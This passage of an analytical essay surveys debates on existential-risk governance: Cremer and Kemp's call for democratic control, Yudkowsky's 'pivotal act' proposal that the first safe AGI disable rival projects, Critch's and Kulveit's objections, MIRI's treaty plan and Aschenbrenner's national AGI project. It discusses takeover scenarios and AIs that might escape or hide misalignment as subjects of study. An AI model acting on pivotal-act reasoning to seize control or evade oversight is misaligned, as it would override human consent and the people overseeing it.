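Cremer and Kemp apply the argument to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some future invention may devastate civilisation unless states greatly strengthen surveillance and global governance. They doubt that the surveillance would work, since there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. They also object that armed forces, large technology firms and powerful states create most of the worst hazards and control most of the surveillance. An authority that could stop everyone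 else's dangerous projects would still be free to continue its own. Bostrom had argued in 2002 that if a country pursued a technology that could destroy the biosphere, others should treat this as aggression and might be justified in infringing its sovereignty. Cremer and Kemp fear that autocrats could use arguments like these for their own ends.

Several people complained on the EA Forum that this was unfair to Bostrom, who had left open whether the hypothesis was true and had discussed the danger of despotism at length. Cremer replied that his intentions mattered less than how readers would take his work. Bostrom had published in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, and in a popular article he had told people with influence over policing or global governance that fundamental changes in those areas might be the only way to stabilise civilisation. Both sides have a point. Cremer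 and Kemp wrote that Bostrom "argues for the need for" extreme surveillance, which leaves out his condition that the hypothesis be true, but an official who wanted such a system could ignore that condition just as easily.

A harder objection concerns Cremer and Kemp's alternative, which is for researchers to take seriously the option of not developing some technologies at all. One commenter could not see how this fitted with their opposition to global governance, because the United States, China and Russia were unlikely to give up militarily useful research unless all of them were forced to. This is the arms-race problem that led Bostrom to the singleton. Cremer and Kemp's best counterexample is the 1976 convention against hostile uses of environmental modification, which states agreed to without a world government. It followed American attempts to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam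 War and seems to have curtailed further research. However, weather modification had not won the war, and states would probably find it harder to renounce a weapon that did.

### The reforms

The paper contains proposals for researchers and for public decisions. Cremer added proposals for the effective altruism movement when she announced the paper on the EA Forum in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021).

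| What would change | Reforms |
|---|---|
| The study of risk | Separate the science of extinction and catastrophe from the ethics of which futures are good; state moral and factual assumptions openly; adopt methods from climate science and disaster research; recruit people with different values and backgrounds |
| Public decisions | Put policy recommendations before deliberative assemblies and wait for a wider group of ordinary citizens to approve them; survey the public about the futures they want |
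| The effective altruism movement | Break up the big funding bodies; rely less on technology billionaires; protect whistle-blowers; pay for critical work; publish how leaders make funding decisions; give members more control over how money is spent |

The research reforms are the least controversial. Most researchers on existential risk started from a list of hazards, such as engineered pandemics and AGI, and asked whether each could kill everyone. Cremer and Kemp also want researchers to study how exposed and vulnerable societies are, how hazards trigger one another, and what damage the responses might do. They would ask how much climate change adds to the overall chance of extinction, rather than whether it could cause extinction alone.

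They defend the public reforms by arguing that democracies make better decisions. They cite Lu Hong and Scott Page's finding that a diverse group of problem-solvers can be more accurate than a less diverse group whose members are individually better. They add that democracies avoid famines and fight fewer wars, and that citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended strong action. They also argue that voters should be unwilling to tolerate a catastrophe that might kill them.

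One commenter replied that such results depend on voters not sharing the same biases, and real voters often do. Another pointed out that governments had imposed Covid lockdowns, in many cases under emergency powers and often with strong public support. This example weakens the idea that democracy automatically restrains extreme measures. An assembly meeting during an emergency might vote for the surveillance that Cremer and Kemp oppose, though it could later vote to end it.

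Some commenters took "democratise" to mean replacing experts with a vote, and asked whether a citizens' assembly should take over from the IPCC. Cremer said no. Assemblies would hear from experts and deliberate before deciding, as several countries' climate assemblies have done. Neither she nor Kemp explained how an assembly could represent the whole world or make a government obey it.

### How the movement received the paper

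The published paper was the 28th version. Cremer wrote that about 20 people had reviewed it, roughly half of them chosen because they were likely to be sceptical. She also wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. Some reviewers engaged with the arguments and improved them. Others, often senior scholars, tried to prevent the paper's publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders. Cremer did not name them, and said she did not know whether the fear was justified.

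Several funders replied under Cremer's post. MacAskill said he was pained to hear what had happened and offered to fund more criticism of longtermism and its practical implications. Another grantmaker said writing such a paper would not count against anyone in his funding decisions, and a third commenter said whoever had predicted a backlash did not speak for Open Philanthropy. These replies suggest that the funders did not plan to punish critics, but they do not show that researchers were free to criticise, because people who depend on a few donors may keep quiet even without a threat. Cremer's account of the pressure rests mainly on her word, although a former adviser vouched for her good faith.

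Commenters also criticised the quality of the argument. One thought the paper attempted too much and often supported a large claim with only a citation or two, and complained that Cremer and Kemp had not presented the case for "differential technological development" (speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones). Cremer answered that nobody had backed that policy with much peer-reviewed evidence either, and that critics of the dominant view had to meet a higher standard than its defenders. She may well be right about the double standard, but the evidence that bans would work better is still thin.

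### Unusual values, majorities and future people

One reply on the forum defends the field's narrowness on the grounds that, if nobody is sure which moral view is right, each view's goals are best served when its supporters have the most influence over what they care about most. On this argument, everyone would gain if total utilitarians led research on existential risk and people with other values led in other areas.

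This works well for research, since nobody is harmed if unusual people study an unusual subject. Another commenter pointed out that it works less well when the researchers propose measures that everyone must live under, such as global surveillance. The defender answered that many groups take part in making policy in a democracy, so a view that dominates a small academic field will not dominate the law. That is a good answer for measures that need legislation, but a company building a dangerous technology or a government acting in secret may not need anyone's vote.

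Other commenters attacked the idea that unpopular moral views deserve extra suspicion. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill were ahead of the majority in their views about women, as was Benjamin Lay in condemning slavery when most people accepted it. Cremer and Kemp can accept these examples because their case for democracy also rests on consent, an argument that does not depend on the experts being wrong.

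The argument from consent is that people who will bear the consequences of a response to existential risk should have a say in choosing it. Every response imposes costs or dangers on people, whether it is to build aligned AGI, ban it or put everyone under surveillance. Which response is worth it depends partly on values, and people reasonably disagree about those. A surgeon needs a patient's permission even if the operation is clearly a good idea, and the argument applies the same reasoning to anyone who takes a risk with the whole species. The abolitionist Benjamin Lay, by contrast, tried to persuade slaveholders to stop and did not risk anyone's life without asking.

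The argument has limits. Eight billion people will never all agree, so consent has to mean approval through some fair procedure, and those who lose the vote will bear risks they opposed. If the technology is delayed, people may die of diseases that a safer version would have cured, and nobody asks their permission either. It is also unclear who should vote. If Americans approved a risky AI project through a fair process, they would still be consenting on behalf of Indians and Nigerians.

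Future people are the hardest case, because they cannot vote. One commenter argued that democracy is less democratic than longtermism in this respect, because it gives them no voice. Another expected a global citizens' assembly to spend much less on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. Cremer and Kemp's claim about voters' self-interest answers part of this, since anything that might cause extinction in the next few decades threatens people who can vote against it. It does not cover a lock-in in which the present generation lives comfortably under rulers its descendants can never remove.

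Letting longtermists speak for future people does not solve the problem, however, because future people cannot correct them. Yudkowsky had warned against politicians who claim to follow Fred's true wishes while Fred is protesting, and people who do not yet exist cannot even protest. A legislature could appoint someone to represent future people and dismiss that person for doing it badly. The present generation would stay in charge but would have to listen to the representative. Neither side in the forum discussion examined this option in detail.

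### After FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the effective altruism movement's largest donors, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. In January 2023 Cremer returned to her criticisms in a Vox essay, *How effective altruists ignored risk*. She wrote that effective altruists often got their ideas past institutional barriers against favouritism and bias, and that this eventually damaged rigour and fairness. She also wrote that disagreeing with the movement's core assumptions had become exhausting.

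FTX's collapse strengthened Cremer's case for reforming the movement, which had come to depend on a donor its members could not hold to account. The collapse has little bearing on whether the techno-utopian approach is mistaken, and the assemblies the paper proposed would not have audited a cryptocurrency exchange. Even the reforms most relevant to the scandal attracted less attention than might be expected. One forum writer, in *If EA community building could be net negative what follows*, was surprised that effective altruists had not discussed Cremer's proposals more in public after FTX fell.

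Cremer and Kemp (2024) revised *Democratising Risk* as a book chapter, putting more emphasis on "response risk", the danger that the field would recommend measures that do more harm than good. They also wrote that the field's approach suited the interests of elites who were adding to existential risk. Kemp also wrote about power in *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of societal collapse in which he describes large states as systems of domination that grow fragile as inequality rises.

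In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) has since directed the argument from consent at AI companies, accusing them of claiming to respect democracy while deploying extremely dangerous technology without the public's agreement. Cremer and Kemp had mostly criticised scholars who recommended risky responses. Torres's charge is more direct, because the companies are creating the hazard themselves. It is also harder for them to answer by pointing to the ordinary policy process, unless they can show that a legislature knowingly approved what they were doing.

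Cremer says that Kemp and Torres had written a very early draft of the 2021 paper before she joined in December 2020, and that the collaboration with Torres ended because she and Kemp wanted to change the paper's content and tone. An opinion article in Common Dreams similarly argues that private firms are building systems that could reorganise political power without the consent of the people affected. This similarity is not evidence of influence, since the complaint that businesses impose risks without asking is much older than the debate about AI.

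The critique had some influence among effective altruists. Between December 2021 and November 2023, 27 posts and comments on the EA Forum linked to Cremer's announcement, including *Doing EA Better*, a long and widely read critique from January 2023. Most discussed the movement's affairs, such as its funding, FTX and its treatment of critics, and none of their titles mentions AI.

There is much less evidence that Cremer and Kemp changed longtermists' minds about who should control advanced AI. MacAskill had at least skimmed their paper, and by 2025 he was warning that a dominant power could use AGI to make its rule permanent. But he could have taken that concern from Bostrom or Caplan, who had both described lasting tyranny more than a decade earlier. His reasons also differ from Cremer and Kemp's. They fear that frightened governments will take powers they never give back, and they question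 whether a catastrophe should be defined by lost future value. MacAskill thinks a permanent regime would be so bad largely because there is so much future value to lose.

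## Pivotal acts: the plan, the objections and the replies

Cremer and Kemp wanted ordinary people to help choose humanity's response to existential risk. In the same period, researchers around Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) were debating a response that most people would learn about only afterwards. Under this plan, the first team to build a safe AGI would use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, a step MIRI's writers called a pivotal act. Any team able to do this would have a decisive strategic advantage, so the argument gave a small group of engineers a moral reason to want that advantage.

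### What makes an act pivotal

The term dates from 2015, when Yudkowsky wrote it up for Arbital, an online encyclopedia. The entry, *Pivotal act*, now defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Until November 2021 the definition also covered disasters, such as the launch of an AI that kills everyone. This made it confusing to ask how hard pivotal acts are, because destroying the world looks much easier than saving it. Yudkowsky agreed to change the definition, and the term has since covered only beneficial acts.

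The definition is deliberately narrow because Yudkowsky worried that researchers would take money meant for "AI safety" and use it for easier work, such as papers on lorry drivers who lose their jobs to self-driving vehicles. Under a looser definition, they could justify almost any subject. They could argue, for example, that unemployment might slow growth, that slower growth might make countries more hostile, and that hostile countries might race to build AI. Under the strict definition, curing cancer is not a pivotal act, because it would leave the danger from AI unchanged.

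Arbital illustrates pivotal acts with a deck of cards in which a red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace a catastrophic one. Humanity keeps dealing until an ace turns up. A company that sells harmless voice assistants has dealt an ordinary card, which leaves the aces in the deck. Raising the chance that the ace is red from 10 to 90 per cent would be pivotal, while raising it from 50 to 51 per cent would be very welcome but not pivotal.

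A pivotal act does not have to destroy anything. In one of Arbital's examples, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed, which gives them about 190 years to work on alignment in one ordinary week. They might still fail, but they would no longer be racing the rest of the world on equal terms. The entry also mentions a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies, but counts it only as a borderline case.

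### The argument for acting first

Few people used the term before MIRI published a series of online conversations in late 2021. In September of that year, Ngo and Yudkowsky had spent several days discussing why alignment is hard. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, was the more optimistic of the two. Yudkowsky told him why he thought somebody would have to carry out a pivotal act, and he made the case again in June 2022 in a long essay called "AGI Ruin". Put together, the argument runs as follows:

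1. An AGI that its makers have failed to align will probably kill everyone.
2. Soon after one project can build an AGI, others will be able to. Yudkowsky expected a period of between three months and two years in which only a very few actors had the technology.
3. Unless someone stops them, at least one of these actors will build a lethal AI.
4. Governments and companies will not stop them by agreement.
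5. No weak action will stop them either. An AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to keep every other project from succeeding.
6. Therefore the first project with an AGI that it can safely direct must use it to do something drastic.

The number of projects matters because each one adds risk. Suppose five more actors gain the ability to build AGI, and each has an 80 per cent chance of handling it safely. The chance that all five do so is about one in three. Yudkowsky would consider 80 per cent far too generous.

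His claim about weak actions is less obvious. He argued that if people could stop every dangerous project with the tools they already have, they could do it now. Since they apparently cannot, the job must need an AI that can solve problems beyond human ability. He compared making such an AI safe to building a system that drives red cars very well but cannot drive blue ones. Both take nearly the same skills, so a system trained to drive one can also drive the other. In his view, an AI able to invent a way to stop all its makers' rivals could also invent a way to kill its makers.

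Ngo looked for a gentler pivotal act and suggested that an AI might do alignment research faster than people can. Yudkowsky answered that such an AI would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail, which he thought more dangerous than designing new machines. He said a program that only proves theorems would be far easier to make safe, so he would change his mind at once if someone found a theorem whose proof would save the world, but neither man knew of one.

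Ngo also suggested that AI might help monitor every AGI project closely enough for the United States and China to work on a joint one, without either fearing that the other was racing in secret. It might also produce demonstrations of the danger that would frighten leaders into slowing down. Yudkowsky thought states would never accept enough monitoring, and that the amount they would accept could not prevent disaster once the know-how had spread. He called an AI that could produce sufficiently persuasive arguments a superhuman manipulator, and thought persuasion was about the worst possible skill to try to align. Ngo did not press the point, saying he was uncertain about geopolitics and preferred to discuss how minds work.

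The two men spent days on whether a planning machine can be safe and a few lines on whether states can cooperate, although Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on both. A reader who accepts everything he says about machines can still reject his conclusion if they are more optimistic than he is about states cooperating.

### Burning all the GPUs

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs" (graphics processing units), the chips on which developers train and run most advanced AI. Nobody could then build a rival system until factories had replaced the chips. He does not propose doing this, because an AI would have to find and destroy hardware all over the world while harming nothing else, and he considers that needlessly hard to make safe.

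Yudkowsky told Ngo that he has a different act in mind, which would be easier to align but equally unacceptable to mainstream politics. He has not said what it is. He uses the example of destroying chips to convey roughly how powerful the AI would have to be and how shocking the act would sound, and he can tell anyone who is outraged that he has no plan to do it.

Because burning every GPU is only a stand-in, Yudkowsky can agree with critics who show that it would be reckless. He has not disclosed the act he has in mind, so nobody can compare its dangers with those of doing nothing. The public case for a pivotal act is therefore that something of this size is necessary, with no specific act for sceptics to examine.

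### What the intention does to a lab

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher in Berkeley, agreed with much of this argument but thought the plan harmful. He wrote the first of two replies, *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, in April 2022, before Yudkowsky's essay appeared. It concerns people who want an AGI team to shut down all other AGI projects by force. Critch counts non-violent methods as force if they violate other people's property or the norms of public communication. His examples are hacking, destroying hardware, mass propaganda and threats. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously supported such a shutdown, and others who joked about it so ambiguously that a stranger might think they were serious.

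Critch's main concern is the harm that planning a pivotal act would do long before any lab has an AGI. A lab that meant to disable its competitors would have to hire people willing to be hostile to the rest of the world, or at least to tolerate hostility. Such people would find it hard to cooperate with other institutions in good faith, and those institutions would stop supporting the lab. As the team grew, its members would also begin to distrust one another, since a newcomer who questioned the plan might seem likely to betray it.

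He returned to the hiring problem in June, from a chief executive's point of view. The lab's engineers would be willing to break into other companies for the greater good. One of them might form a different idea of the greater good, leave with the lab's AI on a thumb drive and use it against the lab.

Rivals would hear of the plan, because staff change jobs and talk. They would have reason to fear for their data centres, and even for their own safety if an attack on their hardware went wrong. This fear would also speed up the race. A company might accept a month's delay to test its system if coming second meant a smaller share of the market, but it would see the same delay as an enormous risk if the winner would destroy its computers. Each lab also wants its own ideas about safety to prevail, and in a winner-takes-all contest it would have only one chance to ensure this.

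Finally, a team that had spent years preparing for one decisive moment would be under great pressure to use its AGI as soon as it worked, before competitors could defend themselves. But that is when it would most need to stop and check whether the AGI was deceiving it.

These are predictions, and Critch had no example of a lab that had tried the plan and suffered for it. By his own account, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not hold the view. But his reasoning about the race needs very little evidence about AI, since any competitor that expects an attack has reason to hurry or strike first. His reasoning about recruitment is more speculative, since armies hire people to prepare for violence against outsiders and many armies remain well disciplined.

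One commenter thought the lab's intentions hardly mattered, because an aligned AGI would explain whether acting alone was a good idea and the humans would follow its advice. This assumes that the lab aligned the AGI with good values and would listen if told to give up its plan. Even then, it addresses only what the lab would do after it had succeeded. Rivals would become frightened years earlier, before there was an aligned AGI to reassure them.

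### Is the argument a fallacy?

Critch also criticized the reasoning for pivotal acts. He had heard dozens of people argue that AGI could cause extinction, that if the first group to build a safe AGI let other projects continue, one of them would probably cause extinction, and that the first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware. He accepted the claims about the danger, except that he would say "the world", rather than "the group", lets other projects continue.

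Critch amended the argument because he thought nothing in it required the lab to do the job itself. Well before it had AGI, a company would probably develop other surprising abilities, which it could demonstrate to influential outsiders who had not believed in them. Those people could then help to bring in regulation. Critch expected the technology industry to supply advice and infrastructure, not leave everything to governments, but he denied that one company must make all the decisions and do all the work.

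Several commenters replied that the people he criticised knew outsiders could help in principle but expected them not to, so they were not making a logical mistake. One wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, since someone who cannot persuade the United Nations to care about AI gains nothing by declaring it the United Nations' job.

The commenters are right that the argument is valid if it includes the premise that nobody else will act in time. Critch is right that people often left this premise out, and it is the one most open to doubt. So the dispute is about politics, in particular how much warning politicians will get.

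Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021) had disagreed on that question in another of their conversations. Yudkowsky expected AI to have little effect on economic output until it was powerful enough to bypass the human economy. Ngo expected its effects to grow more smoothly, because people would do whatever the machines could not yet do. If Ngo is right, leaders will see several years of increasingly alarming systems before the lethal one, and Critch's demonstrations will have time to work. If Yudkowsky is right, there might be little to show them until it is too late.

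Another commenter on Critch's post suggested thinking of technical and political ability as substitutes, so that a group with less of one needs more of the other. Someone with a perfectly aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no allies, and someone who already ruled the world would need no superintelligence. Neither case is realistic, so any workable plan needs some of both. Critch liked this framing, which treats a lab acting alone as one extreme among many possible arrangements.

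Critch thought humanity should develop ways of disabling computer hardware in an emergency, for instance if an AGI escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country was building one unsafely. But he opposed AGI developers planning to do this themselves. Invading other people's property is already dangerous, and using an AGI to do it adds the risk that the AGI is misaligned and hiding it. Critch and Yudkowsky therefore agreed that someone might have to shut down a dangerous project by force, but disagreed about who should be able to do it.

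### The pivotal process

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (June 2022), published shortly after "AGI Ruin", Critch quotes and agrees with Yudkowsky's claim that no weak pivotal act exists, meaning that any single act strong enough to protect the world from AI would be unsafe. Yudkowsky concluded that somebody would have to make a dangerous act as safe as possible, while Critch concluded that nobody should try to bring about the whole change through one act.

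He separates the result from the way people reach it. A pivotal outcome is a state of the world that puts humanity on a much safer path. A single institution might impose it through a pivotal act, or many institutions might each bring about part of it through what he calls a pivotal process.

Critch's example is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure, and a worldwide network of devices can use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. If one company built and operated this system, that would be a pivotal act. In a pivotal process, one group of firms might design the devices, several governments might install them on their own territory, and others might improve network security. Critch admitted that the example was incomplete and asked readers to assume that such a system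 would be enough.

He thinks the process would be safer because the world would change piece by piece. He also thinks it would be easier in some respects, although coordinating many actors takes a lot of work. Nobody would have to worry that one lab was about to transform the world without asking, and no lab would have to recruit people who think like villains. He did not predict that humanity would manage it.

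### The enforcer behind the process

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Critch had made the plan sound gentle by leaving out its frightening parts. He asked who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what violence they would use against countries that refused to take part. He called the operator a "world global dictatorship" and asked whether it would stay friendly to its citizens. He said he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" because it was frank.

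The details of the immune system largely support him. The system has to identify which computers are running a rogue AI, and two commenters in the same thread discussed how this might go wrong. One pointed out that a detector triggered by slight suspicion would shut down innocent people's machines, while a cautious one would miss a rogue AI that behaved discreetly. A precise detector would need constant updates as AI changed, and anyone who corrupted the updates would control the system. The other, a security engineer, thought that careful design could protect the monitoring computers, but doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" described any definite behaviour. He also asked what an American system would do if it located a suspected rogue AI in China or Russia.

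Refusal is the harder problem. If each government controlled the devices on its own territory, no single office could switch off the world's computers, which would protect against tyranny in a way that a lab's private arsenal would not. But a government that wanted its own superintelligence could turn its devices off. The others would have to accept this or stop it by force, and if they always used force, they would together be the enforcer that Yudkowsky described.

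Whether they must always do so depends on how deadly the gap is. Inspections, sanctions and alliances have restrained the spread of nuclear weapons without a world government. India, Pakistan and North Korea built them anyway, but humanity has survived so far. If a single rogue AI would kill everyone, as Yudkowsky believes, a system with even a few such gaps is useless. If the first rogue AIs would do serious but containable damage, an imperfect system might be well worth having, and it could leave refusing countries alone.

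Yudkowsky's reply succeeds against Critch's example, because a complete immune system needs an enforcer with worldwide reach and Critch did not describe one. But the reply does not show that the distributed version is equally frightening. Forty governments that must agree before they act can block one another, and their citizens can object while the system is still being built. These delays are a safeguard unless the danger is immediate, in which case they are a weakness.

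### The case for keeping the option open

Rob Bensinger, who worked on communications at MIRI, defended pivotal acts at greater length in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He welcomed the idea of a pivotal process, but he objected to treating people as villains for thinking a pivotal act might be necessary, because they would then stop saying so and nobody would examine their plans.

He also distinguished two meanings of "safer". A project that adds committees and partners becomes less likely to cause harm itself, but harm may become more likely overall. His example was the United States' restriction of Covid testing early in the pandemic, which reduced the harm from bad tests but caused a shortage that did much more harm. He feared that extra steps would similarly slow down the most careful AGI project until a careless one overtook it. Flaws in a plan involving many institutions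 might also go unnoticed, because nobody could tell which part was supposed to save the world.

Bensinger argued that even if Critch thought there was a 10 per cent chance that humanity would need a pivotal act, making the idea shameful would abandon humanity in those cases. The strength of this argument depends on how preparing for an act would affect the other 90 per cent. Suppose that ten of 100 equally likely futures need an act, and that preparing for one raises the chance of survival in those ten from zero to 30 per cent, which saves three futures. If the preparation also frightens rivals and lowers survival in the other 90 by 5 percentage points, it loses four and a half. The gain and loss are equal when the drop is a little over 3 points. All these figures except the 10 per cent are invented, and nobody has a good way of estimating the real ones.

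Critch and Bensinger disagree less than they seem to, however, because Critch was mainly describing the effects of a lab that intends to attack its competitors, while Bensinger was mainly defending people who want to discuss the possibility. An essay that compares several pivotal acts is much less threatening to rivals than a company that recruits staff to carry one out. But Critch also hoped to discourage ambiguous jokes, and a rival cannot always tell whether a lab is discussing a pivotal act privately or planning one.

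People in the same thread had very different expectations. Bensinger estimated that, if anything saved the future, there was about a 2 to 5 per cent chance that it would be a process. A commenter who favoured gradual change gave almost the same figure for planned pivotal acts.

### A narrower meaning, and a complaint about heroes

Some of MIRI's supporters thought that critics were attacking a looser idea than the one Yudkowsky had defined. In 2022 the LessWrong writer Raemon complained in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* that most people had picked up the term from context, never read the original entry, and used it for anything that might delay AGI by a few years or decades. Under Yudkowsky's definition, a pivotal act must make a large difference a billion years later, which a delay alone does not do.

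Bensinger added in the comments that a delay could qualify as a pivotal act if paired with a way to use the time. If humanity had a second plan that was certain to work within six years, a six-year delay would be enough. Without such a plan, the act must hold off other AGI projects for as long as the work takes. Another commenter usually gave the example of delaying AGI by ten years and solving alignment in the meantime. He thought alignment would be much easier once people could see what an AGI looked like, but still too hard to solve in the roughly six-month lead he believed OpenAI had at the time.

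The narrower definition helps the defenders because it includes acts that damage nobody's property, such as running the fifty researchers at high speed, so a critic cannot assume that every pivotal act is sabotage. It also makes the defenders' task harder. A lab that destroyed every GPU and then did nothing more would have delayed its rivals, but to meet the strict definition it would also have to keep them from starting again.

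Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher in Prague, thought people should drop the term even in its strict sense. In a comment on Raemon's post, he argued that it draws an artificial line through the range of useful actions and encourages people to think up heroic ones. He used nuclear power plants as a comparison. Engineers make them safe by adding many layers of defence and preventing one failure from causing another. Commandos could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and safely stopping the reactor, but nobody designs safety systems to depend on such a raid. He also challenged readers to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years.

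Bensinger replied that AGI is new, so the absence of earlier pivotal acts proves little. He argued that people who assume complex problems rarely need dramatic solutions will not recognize an exception, and that relying on this assumption in such a case will kill them. Kulveit answered that he had never denied that heroism could matter, only claimed that most safety comes from elsewhere. He expected companies to gain some reasons of their own to work on alignment, such as customers' preference for aligned systems, but he did not think this would be enough by itself.

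The power plant comparison assumes a single owner whom a regulator can require to install every layer. Advanced AI has many owners in several countries, and pivotal acts are meant to bypass the problem of getting them all to install the layers. But the comparison also shows that a pivotal act is an odd safety measure, because the whole world would depend on one system working correctly the first time, in the hands of people who could not rehearse.

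### The lab as a government

Holding off rivals for as long as necessary takes more than a single act. If a lab destroyed the world's GPUs, factories could begin making new ones, and angry governments would have good reason to pay for them. The lab would have to discover these efforts, decide which computing was dangerous, stop it, and withstand any army sent against it. It would then be watching the whole world, making rules for it and enforcing them against states, so it would in effect be a world government.

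One reader of Critch's second post asked whether a world with a single dominant power would be good, and expected most people to oppose it, especially if it meant rule by American technologists and their AI. Another proposed, as a solution, that the first person uploaded to a computer should become an "AI tzar" who controls all other AI development through extensive surveillance, which is the kind of rule the objectors feared.

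The lab might limit itself to AI and leave taxes, courts and elections alone, like Bostrom's almost invisible singleton, but nobody else could make it keep to that limit. If it decided that hostile newspapers or foreign alliances threatened its work, it would have the means to deal with those too. Even the least violent proposals raise this problem. Bensinger liked the idea of running thousands of fast copies of the best thinkers, who would follow AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. That would spare most people's property, but the copies would be a police force that answered only to the lab.

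Defenders can point to Arbital, which says that in the good case an AI would prevent hostile superintelligences only temporarily and with acceptable collateral damage. But the lab would decide when the emergency was over and how much damage was acceptable. Yudkowsky's 2004 scheme for a machine guided by humanity's wishes had the same gap.

The other reply is that extinction is worse than an unaccountable lab. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. This makes sense for someone who thinks the alternative is almost certain death for everyone, but it would be a terrible choice for someone who thinks AI has a 5 or 10 per cent chance of causing extinction. A lab that acted on Yudkowsky's estimate would impose it on billions of people who had never heard it. Cremer and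 Kemp wanted to take this sort of decision away from small groups of experts.

Any lab could also use the argument to justify itself, since its leaders may sincerely think that their own system is aligned and that their competitors are reckless. If three labs reason this way, each will conclude that it has a duty to disable the other two, though at most one can be right that it is the most trustworthy.

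### From the lab to the treaty

MIRI now campaigns for an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. Yudkowsky called for a worldwide shutdown of large AI training runs in an essay for *Time* magazine in March 2023. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy work ahead of technical research. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case to a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That November, MIRI's governance researchers published a draft agreement. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban research that could lead to superintelligence.

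The draft agreement, which depends on monitoring that both powers can trust, is very close to something Yudkowsky had rejected. In a 2021 conversation with Ngo, he thought that monitoring every AGI project would be either impossible for states to agree on or too weak to work, and warned that trying it at that time would backfire badly.

MIRI seems to have changed course mainly because it came to expect less from technical work. In 2024 the institute said that alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe. A pivotal act needs an AGI that does what its makers intend. If nobody can build one, no safe project will exist to carry out the act, and a treaty becomes the better hope, even if it is unlikely. MIRI does not seem to have been moved by greater trust in governments, since its researchers concede that the political will for their agreement does not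 yet exist.

The treaty gives up much of the original plan. Governments would negotiate the terms in public, instead of a private lab deciding for the world and acting by surprise, and enforcement would not rely on a powerful AI. The participants would keep their own armies, taxes and laws, so the coalition would not be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, and its two strongest members could restrain each other.

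Under the proposed agreement, nobody may build the dangerous machine, and force remains an option. In his *Time* essay Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be prepared to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He had accused Critch of hiding the enforcer, and his own proposal openly gives that role to states. In Critch's terms the agreement is a pivotal process, though one dominated by two participants. A small country that refused to join would be little reassured that the threat to its data centres came from two governments instead of one company.

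By the strict definition, a halt is at best the borderline case that Arbital describes, because it delays the problem without changing the underlying situation, and somebody still has to use the time. Yudkowsky has favoured making people more intelligent, so that they might solve alignment where present researchers cannot. Arbital had already listed human enhancement as a possible pivotal act.

Critch objected to a lab having the power to carry out a pivotal act, even if its AGI worked perfectly. MIRI turned from labs to states mainly because it stopped believing that any lab would have a working AGI in time, so we can infer little from this change about whether its members came to fear a lab that succeeded.

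## Proposals for a national AGI project and the fear of a race with China, 2024 to 2025

MIRI turned to governments, hoping they would stop everyone from building a superintelligence. In 2024, other writers argued that the United States government would end up building one itself and should do so before China did. Like the lab that planned a pivotal act, the government would use its lead in AI to set terms for the rest of the world. Supporters of this plan thought the government had a stronger claim to that role than any lab, because it already had courts, elections and armed forces under civilian command.

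### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In one chapter, *The Project*, he predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and superintelligence by about 2030. People in Silicon Valley had discussed a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence for years, but the idea reached the mainstream with these essays, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set one up.

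Aschenbrenner expects the government to do little for a long time and then act very fast, as it did in the pandemic. In late February 2020 the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10 per cent of GDP. The atomic bomb project started more slowly. After Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Aschenbrenner thinks the trigger for fast government action on AI might be a system that helps novices make biological weapons, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the leading labs.

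He doesn't expect the government to nationalise the labs outright, though he thinks it might. He compares the likely arrangement to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing. The labs would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), Congress would pay for the chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Once the most dangerous period had passed, companies could develop civilian uses, as Boeing built the 707 airliner after making bombers for the military. Allied democracies would join the project, and other countries would receive some of the peaceful benefits if they gave up trying to build superintelligence.

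Aschenbrenner says his main claim is descriptive, but he also calls the project the only sane option and argues for starting it early, so readers have to judge it as a recommendation too. According to his biography on an event page of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), he had recently founded an investment firm focused on AGI, which gave him some financial interest in the subject.

### Theft, command and time

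Aschenbrenner's most straightforward reason for government control is the risk of theft. An AI model's weights are a file, so a spy who copies them has the model. In his view, no private company could protect the weights against the full effort of Chinese intelligence. That would take severe vetting, constant monitoring of researchers, work in sealed rooms and armed protection for data centres, much of which only a government can provide. He considers this reason sufficient by itself.

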